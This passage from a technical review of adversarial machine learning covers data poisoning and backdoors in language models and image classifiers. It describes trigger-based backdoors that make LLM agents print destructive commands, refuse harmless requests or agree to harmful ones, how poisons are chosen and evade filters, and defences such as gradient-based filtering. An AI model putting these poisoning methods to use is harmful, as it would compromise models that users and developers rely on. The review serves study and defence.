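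Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. When the poisons were sample conversations in which an assistant answered the path trigger with the command, the 4-billion-weight agent's success rate over 32 attempts was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habitual response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never produced the command without a trigger.

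This attack needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests over 32 attempts, in a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough for a simple behaviour but far too few for a complicated one that has to survive later training. The study also can't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as clean data grows, because all three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text.

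Neither team tested crafted text for comparison. The crafted passages in *Winter Soldier* trained the model to give a secret response rather than take an action, and a quality filter could easily spot them. Hu and colleagues argue that documents in ordinary prose should get past such a filter more easily, but they did not test this.

### Choosing which examples to poison

Instead of crafting examples, an attacker can carefully choose which ones to poison. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to respond to a trigger by refusing a harmless request, printing a destructive command or agreeing to a harmful request. They made every poisoned example in the same simple way, by adding the trigger to an existing instruction and replacing the answer. With the number of poisoned examples and everything else fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending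 on which instructions they used.

There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine instructions from 900, and testing one set means fine-tuning a model, so trying every set is impossible. One approach that needs less computation is to use gradients to estimate how much each example would help the attack, as influence functions do, and take the examples with the highest scores. The researchers' method, SAILS, instead trains a small language model to predict from a set's text how well the whole set will work. It fine-tunes the victim model on a few hundred random sets to get training data, scores 500,000 new sets, tests ten of the most promising, and repeats the process using the results.

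The fairest comparison gave each approach 1,500 trial runs:

| Selection method | Refusal | Destructive command | Harmful agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gradient-based score | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Random sets, keeping the best | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

On average, the gradient-based score did no better than testing random sets and keeping the best. It was more useful to an attacker who could run only a few trials. With ten runs, it averaged 40%, compared with 24% for a typical random set.

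Adding up individual scores fails because poisons affect one another. In the refusal task, the four examples that worked best on their own had a 49% success rate as a set. Four copies of the best example had a 0% success rate. A set built one example at a time, by actually testing every possible addition, reached 76%. On a smaller model, expanding the pool from 900 to 50,000 candidates raised the gradient scores of the chosen sets but lowered their success rate from 36% to 16%.

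Muhamed and colleagues also tried a method closer to crafting. They took a set of examples chosen by gradient score and replaced words in one example wherever this raised its score. Success on the refusal task rose from 38% to 69%, but on the other two tasks it stayed at 9–13%, even though the score could roughly double. These mixed results are the nearest thing to a direct comparison of crafted and plain text, but the experiment didn't test gradient matching, which adjusts all the poisons together.

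SAILS doesn't need access to the victim's weights. It reached 72% on the much larger Kimi-K2.5 model through a commercial fine-tuning service, compared with 46% for the best random set. The researchers estimate that a search costs roughly $75 to $150. But their main comparison used only two to five poisons among 100 or 200 clean examples, so small changes can matter a great deal. When they doubled the clean data in one follow-up test, the attack failed completely under one training method but still reached 71% in some runs under another. They did not test the selected poisons against any defence.

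### Filters that inspect each example's weight gradient

Defenders can compute weight gradients too. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for poisons before fine-tuning begins by computing the gradient that each example would produce in the model's final layer. This gradient is a large table of numbers, and a standard method called singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns, each with a strength. The filter measures how evenly the strength is spread over the top 16 patterns. With pⱼ for pattern j's share of the total and k for the number of patterns, the score is:

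H = −(1/ln k) · Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

A score near 0 means one pattern dominates, and a score of 1 means all are equally strong. With four patterns, shares of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% give 0.31, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. According to the researchers, this is because the model learns both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions. The filter searches for a gap between the low and high scores and discards the examples above it.

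The researchers tested the filter on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including one that rewrote the whole question in a biblical style. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the backdoor never worked afterwards. It also caught every poisoned example when the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%, while methods that sort examples into clusters often failed. Checking an example took 20 to 50 milliseconds.

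More than two-fifths of the examples that the filter removed from WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, were clean. When the datasets were entirely clean, the filter discarded about 11% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the others.

The triggers in these tests varied, but the planted response was always an invitation to click on a malicious link, added to the end of the answer. The filter may be detecting that unusual ending more than backdoors in general. None of the attacks used gradient matching, and the results provide little evidence about poisons whose answers look normal.

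Zhao and colleagues tested one attacker who knew how the filter worked. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the question and kept half or more of the correct answer before the malicious ending, hoping to make the gradient look more normal. The filter still caught every poison, but the attacker never optimised the filter's score directly. The researchers leave to future work a stronger attack that would search for text with a low score while keeping the backdoor effective. This attack would be difficult because text is discrete and the attacker would have to differentiate through the gradient calculation itself. Many image defences failed once attackers targeted them directly, which is a reason to wait for that test before relying on the filter.

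### Tracing harm back to the training data

A defender who already has examples of a harmful behaviour can search for training data that would push a model towards it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares each training example's weight gradient with the gradients of harmful responses. Gradient matching uses the same comparison to craft examples, but a defender can use it to find them. To save computation, the method backpropagates through only the last four of the model's main blocks of layers and stores a compressed version of each gradient. Processing 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight graphics processors.

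Models fine-tuned to write insecure code are known to sometimes start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers' first test compared the gradients of harmful answers from two models with this problem to those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time on a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. Because both models had already developed the problem, this is evidence about tracing a fault after training rather than preventing it.

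The second test was preventive. The researchers took Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. They then trained small models on the rest and attacked them with GCG.

| Model | Attack success, all data | After removal by a language-model judge | After removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
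| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The language-model judge removed the same share of the data based on how unsafe the text looked, which barely helped. The gradient method identified text that looked harmless but had harmful effects, such as maths solutions containing program errors, and it mostly preserved the models' abilities. The improvement was still modest, because the attack succeeded at least 30% of the time on every model.

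No attacker had planted any of this data, so the results don't show how well the method finds deliberate poisons. In principle it should be good at finding gradient-matched ones, because their gradients are designed to point towards the attacker's goal. But the defender has to know that goal, so tracing can't search for a backdoor that nobody has seen in action. GradSentry doesn't require this knowledge. Reddy and colleagues did not report a test against an attacker who knew about the filter. Such an attacker might craft poisons that do their damage through the earlier layers, whose gradients the method skips to save time.

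## How geometric manipulation differs from following the gradient

Researchers call several kinds of attack "geometric". Some move the input in space, for example by rotating a photograph. Others use the shape of the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with one label from inputs with another. A third group moves the input's representation inside a network, either along a chosen direction or part of the way towards another image's representation. Geometric attacks overlap a good deal with attacks that follow the gradient.

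### Rotating, shifting and warping images

A small rotation can greatly change most of the pixel values in a photograph, yet people hardly notice it. Moving an image's contents therefore differs from adding faint noise, and a per-pixel budget doesn't describe it well.

The inputs of the three-input classifier can be treated as a strip of three pixels. The attacker can choose only how far the whole strip moves, not how each pixel changes. Shifting (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) one place to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, but the answer is still yes. This change has a length of 0.374, slightly more than the 0.367 that would be enough to change the answer in the most harmful direction. A shift one place to the left leaves the score at 0.9.

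Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, credit a 2015 paper by Fawzi and Frossard with first showing that small rotations and shifts can fool neural networks. Their own question was how an attacker should search for the worst one. If the attacker rotates an image by an angle θ around its centre and then shifts it by (δu, δv), the pixel at (u, v) moves to:

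u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker chooses only a rotation angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. The researchers allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, which is 3 pixels for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images. Moved pixels usually land between grid positions, so the software blends neighbouring values. This blending is differentiable, which lets backpropagation compute how the loss changes with the angle and the shifts.

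The experiments compared three searches. The gradient search took 200 PGD steps on the angle and the two shifts from a random start. The grid search tried 31 angles with five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations. The random search tried ten random combinations and kept the one on which the model did worst.

| Search | Accuracy left, digits | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left, ImageNet |
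|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Ten random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid, 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than the gradient search did on every dataset. Against an ImageNet network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, the gradient search did not lower accuracy, which was 66.05% after the attack and 65.96% without it.

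Plots of the loss against angle and shift show why the gradient search failed. The loss has many low peaks where the search gets stuck, and for digits it also has large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network often fall into separate ranges with safe angles between them. PGD on pixels rarely gets stuck this way, perhaps because an attacker with thousands of values to adjust can usually find some way to keep increasing the loss. An attacker with only three values to adjust may have no way past a low peak. More random restarts would probably have helped the gradient search, but each restart is also a random guess.

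Grid search is practical here only because there are so few numbers to vary. Testing just two levels for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values would require 2³⁰⁷² images. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most harmful rotations and shifts. On some of its models, a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more.

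Even a few extra parameters greatly increase the computation a full grid search needs. If the attacker can also enlarge or shrink the image, there are four parameters, and trying 27 settings for each gives 531,441 combinations. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation with a search called GeoRobust. It treats the allowed range as a box, tests the centre, cuts the box into thirds and keeps dividing the parts most likely to contain a worse result. It needs only the model's outputs and took a few seconds per image on a standard ImageNet network.

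If there is a limit to how fast the model's output can change, GeoRobust will eventually get as close as required to the worst combination. When it stops early, it can estimate how bad the worst case might be, but it bases this estimate on the steepest changes it has found so far, so the result is weaker than a certificate based on a proven limit. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, networks with more weights tended to be more robust, and adding layers seemed to help more than widening them.

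Robustness to pixel changes doesn't carry over to rotations. Engstrom's group tested a digit network trained on PGD examples, and a grid search over rotations and shifts cut its accuracy to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one, at 6.0% against 2.8%. Training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised it further, to 69.2% and 52.8%.

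Much larger models still have some of this weakness. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut a 224 by 224 pixel square from a slightly larger photograph, then moved the square by one pixel, as if someone had turned the camera slightly. The worst one-pixel move changed OpenCLIP's label for 15% of images and DINOv2's for 7%. Both models were trained on huge image collections.

They also used the representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. A one-pixel move changed the match for 43% of images in OpenCLIP and 38% in DINOv2. This test is demanding because two pictures may be almost equally similar, so a tiny change can reverse their order. Shifman and Weiss reduced the problem without retraining. Their method scores every possible smaller square of the image with a fixed formula and gives the network the highest-scoring one, which is usually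 the same part of the scene before and after the move. For DINOv2, this reduced the share of changed matches to about 5%, but accuracy also fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

A warp gives the attacker far more freedom than a rotation. In a 2018 attack by Xiao and colleagues, every pixel has its own small displacement, and a smoothness rule keeps neighbouring pixels moving together. The attacker finds the displacements by following the gradient, as in an ordinary pixel attack. Engstrom and colleagues note that using the gradient requires access to the model or a surrogate, whereas their random and grid searches need only the model's outputs.

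### The shortest way to the decision boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change that would alter a model's answer, measured by Euclidean length. For a linear classifier with score f(x) and weights w, the boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. The shortest path to it is at right angles to that surface:

r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w

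For the three-input classifier, the score is 0.9 and the squared length of w is 6. The change is therefore −0.15 × (2, −1, 1), or (−0.3, 0.15, −0.15). Its length is 0.9/√6, about 0.37, and it reaches the boundary point given earlier, (0.2, 0.45, 0.05). DeepFool then lengthens the change by 2% to cross the boundary, which gives a score of −0.018.

The smallest sign step that reaches the boundary, 0.225 on every input, is about 6% longer than DeepFool's change, but its largest single change is a quarter smaller. If the attacker asks DeepFool to minimise the largest change instead of the length, the formula becomes:

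r = −( f(x) / sum of absolute weights ) · sign(w)

For the same input, this is −(0.9/4) · sign(w), which is exactly the smallest successful sign step.

A deep network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the score as linear near the current input, moves the input to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the answer changes. Suppose a model has one input, a, and its boundary is where the score a² − 1 equals zero. At a = 3 the score is 8 and its slope is 6, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 8/6 = 1.33 and the input moves to 1.67. The next two steps take it to 1.13 and 1.01, close to the true boundary at 1. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to every other class at each step and moves toward the nearest.

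On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage because the sign method isn't designed to minimise the Euclidean length of the change. The test also used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so many images received a larger change than they needed. The slower 2013 method from Szegedy's group is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed changes of 2.3% and took 1.1 seconds per image, while the older method needed 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds.

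DeepFool works well partly because the decision boundary is simpler than the network. *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), describes the boundary near an ordinary image as almost flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few. A boundary can be flat even when the score on either side of it is highly non-linear.

According to the review, random noise must still be about √d times as long as the shortest successful crafted change, where d is the number of input values. An attacker who can search m random directions and their combinations for the best one needs a change only about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest. Searching 1% of the dimensions therefore gives a change about ten times as long as the shortest, which may still be too small to notice.

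### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the predicted label, not the scores, can still find the boundary. In a boundary walk, the attacker starts with an image that the model puts in another class and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. The attacker then tries small sideways steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label.

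Suppose the attacker starts a walk against the three-input classifier from (0, 1, 0), which the classifier labels "no". A binary search along the line from there to the original input finds a boundary point at about (0.263, 0.632, 0.105). This point is 0.418 from the original, already close to the minimum of 0.367.

From this point, slightly increasing the first or third input gives the answer yes, while slightly increasing the second gives no. The attacker now has the signs of the weights, (+, −, +), which are all that a sign step requires. Small changes around the original input would have revealed nothing, since the answer would have stayed yes.

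Testing a photograph one value at a time would take too many queries, so attackers again average over random changes. GeoDA, a 2020 attack cited in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), relies on the boundary being nearly flat. It uses only labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, then uses that direction to find a smaller change. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) applies a label-only attack to networks that process an image as a sequence of patches.

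Geometric attacks that use only a model's outputs get past gradient masking but need many queries, so a service can make them harder by limiting or monitoring queries.

### Interpolating between images to plant a backdoor

A generative model can turn a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Moving gradually from one code to another usually changes the image gradually too, for example from a frog to a horse. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) used this technique to make clean-label poisons and compared them with ones made by PGD.

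The goal was to make a CIFAR-10 network give a chosen label to any image with a small black-and-white pattern in the corner. Adding the pattern to correctly labelled training images hardly worked. Even with the pattern on a quarter of the images in the chosen class, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise those images from their contents, so training did little to make it rely on the pattern.

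The researchers therefore made the images harder to recognise before adding the pattern. For the geometric version, they found latent codes z₁ for an image from the chosen class and z₂ for an image from another class. With G for the generative model, the poison was:

x = G( (1 − τ) · z₁ + τ · z₂ )

With τ set to 0.2, the code moved a fifth of the way towards the wrong class. The gradient version used 100 PGD steps against a separate, adversarially trained network. The Euclidean limit of 300 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about five levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

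With 75 poisons, or 0.15% of the training set, the PGD version succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues give the interpolation results only as graphs, which show a smaller improvement over the simple attack than PGD for most classes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, they call interpolation's success "mediocre" and say that it helped most when they poisoned 1.5% or 6% of a class. In that version, PGD succeeded more than 70% of the time for the airplane class with 75 poisons, but it used larger changes that sometimes made the label look wrong.

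The researchers suggest that interpolation mostly blurs an image. A network can then learn to use the pattern when the image offers little other evidence, but that doesn't teach it to follow the pattern over a clear photograph later. PGD instead adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to rely on the pattern despite contrary evidence. In an experiment that supports this explanation, adding a little random noise strengthened the backdoor, but adding enough to destroy the image's contents weakened it.

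Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, report an even larger gap for deception attacks on handwritten digits. Moving a digit's representation towards the average for the target class, then turning it back into an image, succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 93% for a generator trained with gradients.

However, this is poor evidence that gradients are better. The researchers trained the attacked classifier alongside the generator and rewarded the classifier for mislabeling the generated images, which helped the attack. They also reduced the representations to two dimensions for the geometric method, which discarded much of the information that method might have used. The reported 32% is also doubtful, because the success rates listed for the ten digits average about 39%.

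### Subtracting a trigger from a representation

Finding a direction in a representation may take only subtraction. Suppose two clean images are represented as (1, 2) and (3, 1), and adding a backdoor trigger moves them to (1.5, 5) and (3.3, 4.2). The shifts are (0.5, 3) and (0.3, 3.2), and their average is (0.4, 3.1). Subtracting that average from the first triggered image's representation gives (1.1, 1.9), which is close to its clean representation.

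Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, use this calculation as a defence. With h for the representation at a chosen layer and N pairs of clean and triggered images, they compute:

b = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ h(triggered image i) − h(clean image i) ]

When a suspicious image arrives, the defender subtracts b from its representation and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation, without retraining the network or computing a gradient. The main test used 100 pairs, seven kinds of backdoor and networks trained to recognise CIFAR-10 images or traffic signs. When the researchers chose the best layer, accuracy on triggered images returned to within one percentage point of normal in more than half of the combinations. The weakest result was 84.1%, compared with a normal accuracy of 97.5%.

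One backdoor, WaNet, uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger. Subtraction worked poorly for it at the first two of five positions in the network and best at the third. The warp moves different pixels in different ways, but by the middle of the network its effect is close to a single shift in the same direction for every image.

The defender had an advantage in this test because making the pairs required knowing the trigger. Without pairs, Ahlers and colleagues propose comparing the average representations of separate clean and triggered images, which still requires some examples of each. An attacker could in principle set off the backdoor by adding b to a clean image's representation, but only by altering the network's internal values while it runs. An attacker who can only submit images has to find one that produces the shifted representation, which normally requires another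 search.

### How much of the distinction survives

The methods look quite different when compared by what the attacker needs and can change:

| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker searches | What limits the change | Can a person name the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on pixels | Gradients, from the model or a surrogate | Every pixel value | Usually a maximum per pixel | No |
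| Rotation or shift | The model's outputs | Three numbers | Largest angle and distance | Yes, such as "turned 20 degrees" |
| DeepFool | Gradients, from the model or a surrogate | Every pixel value | The search seeks the shortest change | No |
| Boundary walk | Predicted labels | Every pixel value | Number of queries | No |
| Latent interpolation | A generative model and example images | A point between two codes | Whether the result looks believable | Roughly, such as "a bit like a horse" |

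DeepFool hardly belongs in a separate family from PGD, because an attacker who follows the gradient is already using geometry. Inputs with the same loss form a surface, and moving along that surface leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient's dot product with a direction gives the loss's rate of change in that direction, so it must be zero for any direction along the surface. The input gradient is therefore always at right angles to the surface of equal loss.

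In the three-input classifier, the surfaces of equal loss are flat and parallel to the decision boundary, so DeepFool changes the input in the same direction as the input gradient. Its change is −0.15w, which is 0.52 times the gradient of −0.289w. The first attack on this classifier added 0.6 times the same gradient, so it moved the input slightly further. In a deep network, the surfaces curve and DeepFool's direction can differ from the gradient's, but DeepFool still computes gradients at every step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves describe the two-class version as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size, and Fawzi and colleagues list it among gradient-based techniques.

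Other geometric methods also depend on gradients. Turner's group used 1,000 steps of gradient descent to find each latent code before interpolating, and gradient search produced the smooth warps of 2018. A boundary walk doesn't use the gradient directly, but it can recover much the same direction as the gradient from labels.

It helps to separate which changes the attacker allows from how the attacker searches among them, because the word "geometric" conflates the two. Fawzi and colleagues use one definition for both pixel changes and rotations: the smallest change, within the set the attacker allows, that alters the model's answer. An attacker can search either set with or without gradients. PGD uses gradients to search for pixel changes and Square Attack searches for them without gradients, while Engstrom's group used both gradient and grid searches for rotations.

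The gradient's usefulness depends on which changes the attacker can make. An attacker with only a few numbers to adjust can try almost every combination, and following the gradient may work worse than guessing. With thousands of pixel values, trying every combination is impossible, so the gradient becomes valuable. A defence built against one set of changes may fail against the other, as it did for the adversarially trained digit network. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations with PGD, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

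Rotations and shifts can also cause mistakes when nobody is attacking. A random rotation and shift within the limits lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 60.9%. By contrast, the random pixel noise in Szegedy's digit test caused no errors. A camera can easily tilt by a few degrees but is very unlikely to produce the exact pattern of faint pixel changes that PGD finds.

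## What the attacks reveal about learned representations

Random noise rarely fools an image classifier, but a crafted change of the same size usually does, and a change crafted on one network often fools another. Researchers have three main explanations. The network may be nearly linear, so that thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. Training may teach the network to rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice. Or each layer may encode so many features of the input, such as fur or a green background, that changing some of them disturbs the others.

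### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed the linear explanation. If near-linearity is the cause, a much less linear model should handle the attacks better. The paper tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only about inputs close to a stored pattern. With ε = 0.25, the sign method made it misclassify 55.4% of handwritten digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits with an average confidence of 79.3%.

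However, RBF networks don't generalise well. The researchers also tried more complex non-linear models, and every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to fool.

Linearity can't be the whole explanation. If a linear classifier has the same weights as the true rule, any change that moves its score also moves the true score, so it makes no mistakes for an attacker to exploit. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, worked out when an attacker can change a linear classifier's answer without changing the true score. Suppose the right answer for the three-input classifier, with weights (2, −1, 1), depends only on the first input. The attacker must then leave that input alone, and the shortest change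 that brings the classifier's score to zero is (0, 0.45, −0.45). Its length is 0.64, compared with 0.367 for an attacker who may change all three inputs.

Write ŵ for the classifier's weights and ŵ⊥ for the part of them at right angles to the true weights. An attack of length ε that preserves the true score exists when:

ε · ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|

For random inputs and errors spread over all the weights, Vilucchio and colleagues showed that the probability of such an attack approaches one as the number of input features grows, unless the weights are perfectly aligned with the true ones. With many features, even small errors in the weights therefore make the model seriously vulnerable. These attacks must preserve the exact score, whereas a real attacker only has to preserve the true label. The result doesn't explain why training a deep network produces the particular errors that attackers find.

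### Useful patterns that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of these apparent errors are useful patterns. Training rewards anything that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. With labels y of +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change δ:

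useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two inputs. The first averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The sign of the first input gives the right answer 84% of the time and the sign of the second 98%, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely heavily on the second. If an attacker can shift each input by 0.2, accuracy falls to 79% for the first input and 2% for the second, which makes the second a useful but non-robust feature.

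To find out whether real images contain such features, the researchers trained a network on pictures that looked mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Run a targeted attack on each training image, so that, for example, the network classifies a picture of a dog as a cat.
3. Give the altered image the attacker's label, "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network only on these images, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

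| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random label for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with every class moved to one fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. With random labels, the visible contents of an image are almost useless for predicting its label. With fixed labels they are misleading, because if every altered dog is labeled "cat", a network that learned from the visible contents would classify real dogs as cats. The new network was still right on 43.7% of clean images, so it must have learned something useful from changes that people can barely see.

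The researchers also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. This result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got a robust accuracy of 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

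### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The journal *Distill* published several responses in August 2019, with replies from Ilyas's group. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attacks had added faint traces of ordinary, robust features to the images. He trained a linear classifier on the randomly labelled images, using only ten robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the clean test set. He compared this with a total of 88%, but that matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the leakage may matter more than he suggested. On the images with fixed wrong labels, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% result from those images is better evidence for non-robust features.

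*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when no attack has altered the images. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified. A new network trained on those images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them.

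Ilyas's group replied that the leaked information consists of features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the same association from that label. This is a reasonable answer, but a person can easily see a green background, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself prove that the useful features are invisible to people.

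The most informative challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He crafted attacks that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random weights, continued to give the right answer. With f for the attacked network and fᵢ for the others, his attack minimised:

L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, right label)

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels. With per-pixel changes of up to 8/255, the results were:

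| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: clean images given their true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: clean images given the label that matches the visible contents in training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A new network trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations learned almost nothing about the true classes. The perturbations exploited quirks of one network's weights. He also built a task with no non-robust features, in which a classifier must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 10,000 examples, about a tenth of them mislabelled, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. Ilyas's group accepted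 that such quirks exist, and said they had claimed only that non-robust features cause part of the problem.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks exploit features of the data and how often they exploit bugs in a particular network. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights. If an altered image changed the copies' average output a lot, they concluded that the attack had used features. If the average hardly changed, they called the example a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of PGD's successes with small budgets relied on bugs, while larger budgets mostly exploited features. Feature-based examples and bugs also responded differently to random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. After these changes, ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples crafted not to transfer to other networks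 kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

Adversarial training protected well against bugs, and attackers needed a perturbation budget of about 32/255 to reliably manipulate the remaining features on CIFAR-10. However, the measure counts any weakness shared by networks of the same design as a feature of the data, even if the design causes it.

### How useful the features really are

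A feature that helps a network predict labels may be of little use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on these images with labels and by three methods that don't use labels: filling in hidden patches, recognising two views of the same image, and removing noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, the robust features gave at least 79.1% of the accuracy that the original images gave under every training method, while the non-robust features gave as little as 30.7%.

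Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, much like a backdoor pattern. Their comparison was slightly biased toward that conclusion, because they extracted the features from networks trained with labels. Features extracted from a network trained to fill in patches might have worked better for that task.

Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attack. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust network was right on 4.28%. When the researchers filtered the finest detail out of the images that only the robust network had classified correctly, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. This figure calls for caution because the ordinary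 network had originally misclassified every image in that group, so no change could have lowered its score.

Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence by taking the fine detail from the misclassified images and adding it to images that both networks had classified correctly. The altered images took on the source image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The detail apparently misleads the network only when combined with the rest of its original image, which doesn't fit the idea of a non-robust feature as a faint pattern that has the same effect in any image. Cropping 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the images from the misclassified group, but added a similar number of new ones.

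### Features that share directions

The superposition explanation looks at how a network stores features. A layer's representation is a list of numbers, h. Researchers often model it as a sum of directions, one for each feature, with aᵢ for how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ for its direction:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

If the list has at least as many numbers as there are features, every direction can be at right angles to all the others, and the network can read each feature separately. With more features than numbers, some directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. This is common. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to tell 1,000 classes apart using 512 numbers. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one image.

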